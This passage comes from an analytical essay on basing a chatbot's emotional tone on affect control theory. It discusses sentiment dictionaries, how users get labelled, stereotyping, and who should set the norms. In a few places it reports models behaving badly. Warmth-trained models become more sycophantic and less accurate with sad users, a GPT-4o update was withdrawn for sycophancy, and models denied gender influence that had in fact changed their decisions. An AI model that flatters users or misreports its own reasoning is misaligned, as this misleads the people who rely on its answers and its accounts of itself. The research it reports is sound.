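A developer could delete entries such as "victim" and "schizophrenic" or raise their scores to neutral, but would have to look beyond insults. "Alcoholic" (-2.25), "battered woman" (-2.02), "sick person" (-1.02) and "widow" (-0.41) all have negative evaluations, and the people they describe are among the most likely to seek comfort from a chatbot.

The unisex equations are a milder remedy of the same kind, provided "so that gender can be suppressed in an analysis". They remove the differences between how women and men form impressions but leave the separate entries for "woman" and "man" in place.

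An edited dictionary no longer describes the culture, which matters when the user asks about other people. Someone deciding whether to tell colleagues about a diagnosis needs an honest estimate of how they may react, and an edited dictionary would make telling them look safer than it is. A developer could use the measured ratings to predict other people's reactions and edited ones for the chatbot's own replies. That would be more sensible than using one table for both, but the edited ratings would express somebody's judgement of how people deserve to be treated, which survey data cannot supply.

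### How a system decides who the user is

The ratings of "victim" matter only if the system gives the user that label. Joseph and Morgan (2021), in *Friend or Foe*, call the prediction of which label one person will apply to another the "identity labeling problem". Affect control theory can address it by calculating the deflection for each possible label and preferring the lowest. With two labels, a and b, Joseph and Morgan convert the scores into a probability:

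P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(Dₐ − D_b))

If label a produces two points less deflection than label b, the predicted chance that someone chooses label a is about 88 percent. This method works well when behaviour reveals something about the person. For example, if someone attacks an enemy, "bully" fits better than "grandmother".

Affect control theory is poor at predicting who someone is when their behaviour is ordinary. Many people talk, assist and forgive, so observers guess a person's identity from other cues. A name may suggest age and gender, and if a doctor is assisting someone, that person is probably a patient. Joseph and Morgan therefore added two kinds of information to the three EPA dimensions: traits such as age and gender, and associations between roles. Their model, Latent Cognitive Social Spaces, calculates separate deflections for feelings, traits and associations, then takes their weighted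 sum.

The combined model was tested on 78 American residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, who chose between two labels in each of 40 short situations. In some situations, the actor was named Ethel, Harold, Brittany or Johnny. On average, participants guessed that someone named Ethel would be about 73 and someone named Brittany 29. The combined model's predictions differed from the share of participants choosing each label by an average of 10.9 percentage points, compared with 24.3 for affect control theory alone.

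When names or associations were informative but the feelings hardly differed, the theory alone was off by an average of 50.6 points. That is worse than always predicting an even split, which can never be off by more than 50. The comparison somewhat favours the combined model, because the researchers fitted its weights to the participants' answers and set the strength of each trait and association by hand, but the cues clearly mattered to the participants.

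This success is also a danger in a chatbot, because the model counts as accurate when it predicts what strangers would call Ethel, even if the strangers are wrong. The better model would label a 22-year-old Ethel a "grandmother" more often than a less accurate one would. A chatbot could make similar guesses from a username, a voice, a spelling mistake or a question about pensions.

### One user with two labels

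Suppose Ethel, a 73-year-old retired scientist, asks a chatbot how to deal with a doctor who dismissed her symptoms. The system could label her a "senior citizen" or a "scientist". The Indiana raters rated both as good, but they rated the scientist as much more powerful (1.70 against -0.60) and somewhat livelier. The equations then give the following best acts.

| Label for Ethel | Assistant's act toward Ethel | Ethel's act toward the doctor |
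|---|---|---|
| Senior citizen | (1.46, 0.51, 0.22) | (1.50, -0.11, -1.26) |
| Scientist | (1.74, 0.39, 0.32) | (1.78, 0.97, -0.02) |

The assistant's tone hardly changes toward someone whose label makes her seem weak but good, because a recipient's goodness affects the assistant's best act much more than her power does. This is reassuring about many labels for age and gender, but it doesn't help people whose labels are rated low on goodness.

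Ethel's own expected behavior changes more. As a senior citizen, she should be pleasant and quiet with the doctor. As a scientist, she should be equally pleasant but about a point more powerful and more than a point livelier. If the chatbot used these figures for advice, it would encourage her to insist on an examination if she were labeled a scientist, and to accept what she was told if she were labeled a senior citizen. The label would also affect how the system interprets her messages, since a forceful complaint would seem more out of character from a senior citizen.

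The dictionaries themselves can lead a system to guess the user's gender. According to actdata, they usually include codes showing which genders each identity typically applies to. A chatbot that used these codes to rule out unlikely labels would first have to decide whether the user was a woman or a man.

### Using only the role in the conversation

A developer can avoid much of this by labelling users only by what they are doing, for example "patient", "customer" or "employee". Calling someone a "patient" instead of a "schizophrenic" lowers the deflection of the assistant's help from 6.0 to 2.3. Replacing "victim" with "survivor" lowers it from 9.9 to 3.5.

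These figures also show that the predicted reply depends heavily on a choice of word that the user never sees. Situational roles have stereotypes too. The Indiana raters saw patients as rather weak and quiet, so Ethel would still look less powerful as a patient than as a scientist.

The main drawback of a rule against demographic labels is that the system would ignore facts that ought to change its reply, such as the age of the 14-year-old who used Character.AI. The rule would need an exception for children, and probably other exceptions, such as one for a user who asks about racism at work.

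BayesACT offers a different remedy by learning a profile from the conversation, so it can estimate that a user expects respect without naming a group. But Joseph and Morgan point out that it still needs a starting distribution over identities, and a stereotype can enter there. Suppose the name Ethel leads a system to start with nine-to-one odds in favour of "senior citizen" over "scientist", and each of Ethel's messages is three times as likely to come from a scientist as from a senior citizen. The odds are even after two messages, and the probability of "scientist" reaches three in four after the third. If the odds had been even at the start, it would have reached three in four after one message.

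A developer could start every user with the same distribution, but the chatbot would then adapt more slowly to everyone. Learning from feelings alone can also produce odd results. Joseph and Morgan cite a published simulation in which two BayesACT agents came to agree that one of them was a "conservative" and the other a "great grandmother". The profiles fitted the agents' behaviour, but the labels make little sense as a pair. Adding associations between roles would reduce such errors but also bring back some of the stereotypes the developer wanted to avoid.

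### One average for a whole country

Even with fair entries and a correct label, a system can apply a country's average to everyone in it. Suppose 60 percent of people in a country want a formal reply from a counsellor and 40 percent want an informal one. A system that always chooses the reply that best fits the average will give everyone a formal reply, including the 40 percent who don't want one. Human counsellors also have expectations about their clients, but counsellors differ, and a client who dislikes one can try another.

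For a minority, the average may consist mostly of outsiders' opinions. The low score for "gay" describes how Indiana students felt about gay people, and a gay user is unlikely to feel the same way. People can also disagree about the causes of someone's situation. Hunzaker (2017), in *Cultural Cognition and Bias in Information Transmission*, found that American liberals and conservatives shared most of their associations with poverty but differed on a few important ones, such as laziness or a lack of government support. Those differences predicted their views on government aid. A single score for "unemployed person" hides this disagreement, which may matter a great deal to an unemployed user.

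Separate dictionaries for subgroups are an obvious remedy, and researchers have made some, such as the 1980 ratings of behaviours by gay men in San Francisco that are included in actdata. But more subgroups require many more respondents. To get 30 Black raters for every concept, the Indiana survey would have needed 450 Black respondents instead of about 24. Separate dictionaries for every combination of three racial groups, two genders and two age groups would require 5,400 respondents and, at 27 minutes each, about 2,400 hours of their time.

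Differences between small subgroups can also arise by chance. In the Calcutta dictionary, 20 men rated the goodness of "friend" at 2.73 on average, and 20 women rated it at 2.34. If individual ratings vary as much as they did for "jeweler" in the American survey, each average has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the gap may be due to chance. A chatbot that used both figures could treat women and men differently because of sampling error.

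Subgroup dictionaries also require the system to assign each user to a group, so the label matters more. A mixed-race user or a recent migrant might fit none of the categories, and if the system guessed wrong, it would apply another group's norms with greater confidence.

A chatbot can avoid the guess by asking users what they prefer. Users could choose a tone, or rate themselves on the same three scales that the surveys use. An extension of affect control theory uses ratings of "myself as I really am" to explain which identities people choose. Setting three sliders would take a few seconds, and users could change them at any time.

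But self-ratings have a serious weakness in emotional support. Someone who feels worthless may rate themselves as bad and weak, and a system that tries to confirm identities would look for replies that fit this view. Kroska and colleagues describe a study by Kaitlyn Boyle and Kimberly Rogers in which students' feelings about themselves predicted their later symptoms of depression, and students whose self-evaluation improved had fewer symptoms. A developer should therefore ask such users how they want the chatbot to speak to them, rather than have it try to confirm their opinion of themselves.

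### Evidence that people and models repeat the stereotypes

Hunzaker's experiments show how stereotypes survive when people pass on a story. Participants retold a story about someone who had lost a job, and each retelling went to the next participant. The main character either ended up unemployed and short of money or received training and found work. People used more material that fitted negative stereotypes of the poor when the story ended badly. Hunzaker interprets this as a way of justifying the character's misfortune, much as the theory predicts that observers will blame a victim.

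In another experiment, Hunzaker used deflection to measure how well each piece of information fitted the culture. People at first remembered surprising, high-deflection information more easily, but they tended to change it until it fitted better. This supports the theory as a description of people. It is also a reason to worry about a chatbot designed to lower deflection, since it would systematically make the same kind of correction.

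Language models have biases even without affect control theory. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) gave news headlines to four models (GPT-5.4 mini, Nemotron 3 Nano, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5) and told them to pretend to be people of different races, genders and ages. Each model rated its simulated reaction on six scales, including anger, fear and confidence. The models simulated more negative reactions for Black personas than for white ones in 82 of the 84 comparisons with a statistically significant difference, and the pattern also appeared with headlines unrelated to race. Reactions were mostly more negative for Asian and female personas too, while the effect of age varied.

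Telling the models whether a headline was true or false changed their reactions a great deal but left the racial differences in place. A developer who corrects one part of a chatbot's behaviour therefore can't assume that other parts will improve too. The study compared personas with one another and had no ratings from people, so it cannot show whether Black and white readers would react differently. It also tested how models imitate members of a group rather than how they reply to them, and a model could imitate Black users badly but still reply to them as warmly as to anyone else.

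*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) tested decisions instead of emotions. The study used dilemmas in which two people propose different solutions, and changed only their genders. Swapping the genders changed the decision in 8.1 percent of cases on average across seven models. When a model favoured the same gender before and after the swap, it usually favoured the woman, and for six of the seven models it did so in more than three-quarters of such cases. If this reflects a stereotype, it favoured women's proposals. Most of the models were small or old, and the overall preference was slight, with women's proposals chosen between 52 and 55 percent of the time.

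These studies measured how people retell stories, how models imitate groups and how models settle dilemmas. None tested whether a chatbot that uses affect control theory strengthens its users' stereotypes. This effect is plausible because the chatbot would repeat the same norms to many people, but users might ignore its tone or notice the bias and object.

Researchers could test this prediction with Hunzaker's method by having a chatbot retell the story of the lost job at one point in the chain, sometimes with a deflection filter and sometimes without. If later participants used more stereotypes after the filtered version, that would partly support the prediction. A longer study could measure how users rate "unemployed person" before and after a month of conversations.

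### What a published table makes visible

Because the theory's numbers are public, anyone can find these problems. A critic can point to the entry that makes helping a victim score so high, calculate the effect of changing it, and check whether the developer has changed it. Before releasing a chatbot, a developer could use a computer to test the same supportive act with every likely label and, within seconds, list the labels for which a reprimand scores better than help.

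Finding similar biases in a language model takes much more work. AlDahoul and colleagues used a persona design that requires about 86,000 calls to each model and covers only 12 kinds of people and one kind of task. Prompting the model for its reasons is quicker but unreliable. When Liu and colleagues asked each model whether gender had influenced its decision, the reply was often no, even in cases where changing the genders had changed the decision.

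The developer would still need to test the replies after correcting the dictionary. Even if the target is the same for a doctor and an unemployed person, the language model that writes the replies might address one of them more coolly. The test would be to send the same complaint many times, changing only the label, and have people who don't know the labels rate the warmth of the replies.

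## Whether a chatbot should confirm expectations, and who decides

Affect control theory predicts which replies people will find normal, but a reply that seems normal can harm the person who receives it. So even after removing every prejudiced entry from a sentiment dictionary, a developer could lack a reason to follow it and would still have to decide which replies are good.

### From a prediction to a rule

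The case for low-deflection replies assumes that matching a population's feelings is a good aim, which the equations can't establish. They might show that a calm reply fits people's feelings about assistants and employees better than an indignant one, but not that the chatbot should therefore be calm. Campos-Castillo and colleagues want to steer chatbots away from replies that people widely agree are inappropriate. Wide agreement is some evidence that a reply is bad, but weaker evidence if the people who agree are not the ones the reply affects.

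The best argument for confirming expectations is that people find an expected tone easier to understand and trust, and less distressing. Ease of understanding is the most convincing reason. If a chatbot answers a complaint about a boss with a joke, the user has to work out whether it misread the message, and someone who is already upset shouldn't have to. But a chatbot can also make an unexpected tone understandable by explaining it, for example by saying that it will be blunt because a deadline is close.

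Trust in a chatbot is useful only if the chatbot deserves it. In *Who Cares?*, a 2026 workshop paper, Branch and Covaci argue that a caring tone raises people's expectations of what a chatbot will do for them. They cite a study of a vaccination chatbot in which supportive phrasing made people feel less autonomous when the chatbot often failed to answer their questions. A tone that fits the role of "counsellor" perfectly could mislead users if the chatbot can't do what counsellors do.

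Affect control theory distinguishes deflection from unpleasant feelings. Identity control theory, a related theory developed by the sociologist Peter Burke, links them more closely because it treats any mismatch with a person's identity as stressful, even a flattering one. If Burke is right, low deflection would be a reasonable proxy for comfort. The evidence that Robinson and colleagues review is mixed. Jan Stets found that people who received more than they had earned felt better, as affect control theory predicts. But Burke and Michael Harrod found that newlyweds had more negative emotions if their spouses thought better of them than they thought of themselves.

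### A user who feels worthless

The argument from comfort is hardest to apply to people who expect to be treated badly. The theory's best-known evidence that people seek confirmation even when it hurts is Robinson and Smith-Lovin's 1992 experiment, in which some students preferred to keep working with a critic.

The psychology students read from *Jonathan Livingston Seagull* for three minutes. They believed the two raters were helping to develop a new way of coding communication. The researchers recorded how the students felt after the first evaluation, then asked which rater they wanted to work with in the next part. Criticism made students feel bad regardless of their social self-esteem, so those with low self-esteem who chose the critic did so despite feeling bad.

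The result is narrower than a chatbot designer might assume. Many questions on the self-esteem scale were about public speaking and self-presentation, and its scores were unrelated to general self-esteem or depression. The students may just have thought they were poor speakers and preferred a rater who seemed accurate. A user who writes "I am worthless" makes a much broader claim, and choosing a partner for a laboratory task is very different from choosing whom to confide in.

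Earlier research suggests that even people with low self-esteem don't want criticism on every subject. In the three studies reported in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?* (Swann, Pelham and Krull, 1989), participants with low self-esteem, like those with high self-esteem, preferred to hear about the qualities they liked in themselves. They sought unfavourable feedback about qualities they already disliked. A user who feels worthless at work may therefore reject "you're brilliant at your job" but accept a remark about being a loyal friend, if they believe that about themselves.

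Minimising deflection is a poor aim here because of how the theory predicts emotions. It estimates the goodness of an emotion as roughly twice the goodness of the impression, minus that of the identity. For a user who rates their own goodness at -1.5, the table shows the results of three replies that leave them with different impressions of themselves.

| User's goodness after the reply | Predicted pleasantness of emotion | Amount added to deflection |
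|---|---|---|
| -1.5 | -1.5 | 0 |
| -0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

If a user has a low opinion of themselves, a reply that adds no deflection leaves them feeling as bad as that opinion implies. Any reply that makes them feel better than that adds deflection, which grows with the square of the improvement.

The system's recommendation depends on whose sentiments it uses. If it labels the user an "employee", a role that Americans rate as fairly good, it will favour a pleasant reply. If it uses the user's own low self-rating, it may favour a reply as lukewarm as the assistant's best act toward a "schizophrenic", which had a goodness of 0.75. Someone in despair could easily take such a reply as agreement with their low opinion of themselves.

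Good counselling often has to change what a person expects. Robinson and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Linda Francis of two support groups, one for divorced people and one for people whose spouses had died. Members arrived with negative identities. The divorced saw themselves as failures at marriage, and the bereaved felt responsible for their partners' suffering and death. The group leaders emphasised good, powerful and lively identities that members could still hold, rather than working directly on their painful feelings. They also portrayed the former partners as responsible for what had happened, then encouraged members to forgive them, which supported the new identities.

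The theory describes these steps well, since the leaders changed the identities against which members measured events. But the leaders' decision that members should stop seeing themselves as failures didn't come from the theory. Their method is also risky for a chatbot, which hears only one side of a story. If it makes a user feel better by portraying an absent boss or spouse as a bad person, it may be unfair to that person and encourage the user to act on a false picture.

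A better reply to "I am worthless" would probably take the feeling seriously without agreeing that the user is worthless, ask what happened, and mention something specific that the user values about themselves. It should also ask about safety, since the statement can be a sign of suicidal thoughts. For someone in crisis, Branch and Covaci suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by prominent steps for reaching human help, without implying that the chatbot will keep the person company afterwards.

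### A boss whom everyone obeys

Now suppose that the boss regularly humiliates the user, and people where the user lives expect subordinates to accept this quietly. A system that minimised deflection might advise an apology and phrase the advice kindly. That advice could be bad even if the dictionary were accurate and the user recognised the advice as what everyone around them would say.

Sentiment surveys don't show whether people approve of the expectations derived from them. Raters report how good, powerful and lively a boss seems, and some employees may rate bosses as powerful because they fear them. A chatbot that chooses low-deflection replies treats this fear as part of the norm.

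The same ratings are still useful for predicting consequences. If open anger at a boss would shock colleagues, the user should know that before sending an angry message. The chatbot could help the user write a message that respectfully asks for a private meeting but makes clear that the insults must stop. It could also suggest keeping dated notes or talking to a trusted senior colleague. It should not tell the user that the boss was entitled to humiliate them.

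The objection that a chatbot imposes a foreign standard on the user is strong when the chatbot urges everyone to confront their boss, because the user might lose their job and the developer would not. It is weaker when the chatbot only declines to endorse the boss's abuse, since the user can still decide what to do. People who live under a norm of deference may also disagree about how much a boss can demand, and an average rating hides that disagreement.

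Keeping deflection low could also remove a reason to change the situation. Campos-Castillo and colleagues take their proposed threshold from research that uses high deflection to help explain why people start social movements. Robinson and colleagues summarise Lory Britt and Heise's analysis of how movements for a stigmatised group turn shame into pride, often through fear and anger. Employees who shared their anger at a boss might complain together, but a chatbot that calmed each of them separately could make that less likely.

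### What people want from a reply

Studies of users' preferences test a different aim from confirming expectations. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?* (Huang, Xu and Hong, 2026), 51 people chose between non-emotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies to 12 situations, such as a promotion, a break-up or a quarrel with a parent. Afterwards, they gave the moderate and deep replies almost identical average satisfaction ratings (7.98 and 7.96) and rated the non-emotional ones much lower (4.96). Opinions of the deep replies varied more, and some people found them exaggerated or artificial.

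Preferences depended on the situation, and gender had no clear effect. Participants more often chose deep emotion for good news and moderate emotion for regret over past mistakes, but the study was too small to establish differences between particular situations. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should adapt to users' situations rather than to assumptions about who they are. This supports labelling users by their situation, but most participants were young adults, and the study didn't compare cultures.

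People may also like a chatbot's replies without wanting a chatbot to comfort them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. They then chose between decks of cards labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and received a reply that really came from that source. GPT-4o generated the AI replies.

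In the first study, 152 people chose the human deck 57.1 percent of the time, but they rated the AI replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale that covered qualities such as empathy and comfort. The second study, with students, had similar results. The third used carefully selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders, and also included happy events. People chose humans 62.1 percent of the time, and the AI's lead in the ratings shrank to about 0.2 points. The preference for humans was therefore modest, and in the first study a quarter of participants chose the AI more often than not.

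In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that people who use AI more often were no more willing to choose its empathy. He also suggests that someone might accept a clumsier reply from a close friend because the friend knows them, whereas the human replies in these experiments came from strangers. Wenger adds that AI empathy might be most valuable when no human is available. A developer who looked only at ratings of replies would miss the wish for human contact. The deflection score also leaves it out, because it covers only the event between the chatbot and the user. A chatbot could respect the wish by helping the humiliated user decide which friend or colleague to call.

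A neutral tone may be better in some settings. Branch and Covaci had two versions of GPT-5.2 answer the same messages, one warmly and one in a neutral, procedural style. One message came from an imaginary user, perhaps with dementia, who thought the chatbot sounded like their daughter and asked it to come and sit with them. The warm version said it was not the daughter but offered to "stay here" while the user called someone. Branch and Covaci think a confused person might remember the warmth and miss the correction, so they prefer the neutral style for such users.

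In another example, a public agency's chatbot expresses sympathy about an application the agency has rejected, so it seems to take the user's side while representing the agency. The humiliated employee could face the same problem if the employer runs the chatbot. A sympathetic reply might lead the employee to confide things that the company can read, so the chatbot should first explain who will see the conversation. Branch and Covaci argue from these examples and didn't test the replies with users.

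### What warmth can cost

Systems such as the life coach AvataRena add a tone to whatever the language model would otherwise say. This works only if the content stays the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that changing the tone may also change the content.

In one study, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. Apart from the smallest model's score on a knowledge test, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely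 changed, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem.

The loss of accuracy was greater when users seemed vulnerable. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. A humiliated employee might write, "I feel terrible, and I suppose I can't complain because I'm still on probation." If the law does protect them, this is the kind of message a warm model is most likely to answer sympathetically but wrongly.

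The researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on a new style does not by itself explain the damage. Simply instructing models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects. The models tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, are now old, and the researchers do not claim that every way of making a model warm does this damage. They suggest training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists.

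The study didn't test affect control theory, whose target tone is not always warm, but it shows that developers can't judge a tone system by tone alone. They should ask the chatbot factual questions with and without the tone instruction, including questions in which a sad user states a false belief, and check whether the answers change.

### Other aims than the lowest deflection

Campos-Castillo and colleagues' filter sets a maximum for deflection instead of seeking the minimum, so it leaves room for replies that improve a user's opinion of themselves. The rule for emotions gives a rough idea of how much room. If a reply changes the impression of the user's goodness by d points, it changes the pleasantness of their emotion by about 2d and adds d² to the deflection. With a maximum deflection of C, the greatest possible improvement is therefore:

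improvement = 2√C

A maximum of 4 would allow an improvement of up to four points, but only if nothing else in the event caused any deflection.

The formula also gives the filter a flaw. Deflection squares each difference, so raising someone one point above their usual standing adds as much deflection as lowering them one point below it. An unexpected kindness and an equally unexpected insult therefore count the same in this part of the calculation. The threshold could also be far too loose, since an event that provokes a social movement is probably much worse than a rude reply.

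A minimum level of respect would limit how unkind a reply could be, but not how kind. A developer could require, for instance, that every reply have a goodness of at least 1.5, whatever label the user has. The equations could still choose the best act that met this condition. For the user whose calculated reply has a goodness of 0.75, the system would raise it to exactly 1.5 and adjust the power and activity to match. However, someone has to choose the number, and cultures differ in how they show respect. The developer also can't detect a pleasant lie or a patronising compliment from three ratings, and would need further rules about content, such as never agreeing that a user is worthless and never softening a fact until it becomes false.

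The user could also set the target. Huang and colleagues recommend making control over emotional style visible, and a setting such as "calm and direct" would work without the chatbot guessing the user's nationality. But people don't always know in advance what they will like. In the study, 23 of the 51 participants changed their general preference after seeing examples, and by the researchers' counts, all six who had initially asked for non-emotional replies later wanted some emotion. A person in despair might also ask the chatbot to be cruel, and someone with a false belief might ask it never to disagree.

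These aims can work together if the developer sets the minimum level of respect and the rules about truth and safety, and users choose a tone within those limits. The system would then treat deflection as a warning that a reply may surprise people. It could explain or rephrase the reply, but it wouldn't have to abandon a reply just because it was kinder than the user expected.

### Who has the authority to set the norms

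The people who rated the words in a dictionary have the weakest claim to set a chatbot's rules, even though the chatbot relies on their ratings. Researchers asked them how they felt about "boss" or "comfort", not how a machine should treat a stranger in distress. They might have answered differently, or refused, if they had known about that use. The researchers who compiled the dictionary had more influence because they chose the words, the scales and the sample, but they did so to describe a culture.

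Developers have the most power in practice, because they choose the dictionary, the labels and the aim. They can also test and correct the system, so they should be responsible for its minimum standards. But their interests may conflict with users' interests. A company that profits from long conversations could favor a tone that keeps people chatting over one that encourages them to talk to a friend.

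Users have the best claim to decide how a chatbot speaks to them, but they don't represent everyone in their country. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries about using AI for emotional support. In Britain, 59 percent had done so, but in France, Germany and the Netherlands only about 20 percent had. In those three countries, a representative survey of feelings about "a chatbot" would mostly record the views of people who had never used one for support. Surveying only users would instead skew the results toward people with more education and higher self-rated social status, since users tended to have both.

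The survey is also a reason not to rely too much on nationality. After the researchers accounted for demographics, country explained only 4 to 6 percent of the variation in how users saw these systems. They conclude that demographics matter more, but much of the remaining variation could be individual. The countries were all Western, and the questions were about trust, benefits and use rather than tone, so a comparison of Germany and Morocco might find larger differences.

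Chatbots also affect people who never use them, such as a boss whom a user decides to confront or a group whose label has a low score. People with psychiatric diagnoses have a better claim than Indiana students to decide how a chatbot should treat someone with such a diagnosis. A developer could pay a panel of them to review the labels and sample replies, and let the panel block a release, since otherwise the developer would still make the decision. Members of a community may also disagree with each other, as when a panel of senior employees approves of more deference than their junior colleagues would.

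### How Anthropic and OpenAI set their rules

The developers of the best-known chatbots start from written principles. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants its model, Claude, to be very helpful but also honest, considerate and concerned for the world. It also wants Claude to offer emotional support without becoming a person's only source of it, and to avoid making the world less diverse. None of these aims depends on what most people expect from an assistant.

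OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, whose February 2025 version states that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" and may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents that version as a commitment to "customizability, transparency, and intellectual freedom", with guardrails against real harm. This resembles letting the user set the tone within the developer's limits.

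OpenAI also aims to make its models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. The researchers' experiments suggest that these aims could conflict with the companies' commitments to honesty unless training rewards both warmth and honesty. OpenAI has already had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o's personality because it made the model more sycophantic.

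The written principles give the chatbot a reason to disagree with a user who feels worthless, which the theory does not. They are much less precise about culture. A principle of respect for diversity doesn't specify how a counsellor's tone should differ between Rabat and Berlin, so the model has to rely on its own, often inaccurate, picture of each place. An affect control dictionary gives a definite answer that outsiders can check, although its data may be old or unrepresentative.

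A chatbot may also fail to follow either kind of rule. Anthropic writes that its constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior" but that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". A language model can likewise miss a calculated target when it turns that target into sentences.

The public can hold the people who wrote the companies' principles responsible, but those people work for the companies. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the rules helps people understand them, but people can shape them only if the company has to act on what they say.

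### What a developer would have to disclose

A developer who used affect control theory could explain more specifically than either company where a chatbot's tone comes from. The developer would need to publish more than the equations, because the tone also depends on choices that the equations don't show.

| Choice | What the developer should publish | What outsiders could then do |
|---|---|---|
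| Dictionary | Its name and version, the equations used with it, and any translated or estimated entries | Repeat the calculation |
| Date | When people rated each important concept | Find outdated entries and mixtures of old and new data |
| Population | Who the raters were, how many rated each concept and how far they disagreed | Judge whether the ratings suit the chatbot's users |
| Edits | Every score the developer changed or removed, with the reason and who approved it | Separate measured feelings from the developer's own judgements |
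| Labels | How the system chooses identities for itself and the user, and whether users can correct them | Test whether a name or diagnosis changes the reply |
| Aim | Whether the system minimises deflection or only limits it, the threshold, and the rules that override it | Check how it treats users who expect bad treatment |

Few users would read such a table in the middle of a bad day, so they need a short notice they can act on. For example, a chatbot that used the Indiana dictionary could say that it bases its tone partly on the feelings of American students surveyed between 2002 and 2004, and that it currently classifies the user as an "employee". It could add that users can change either setting, and many would probably change at least one.
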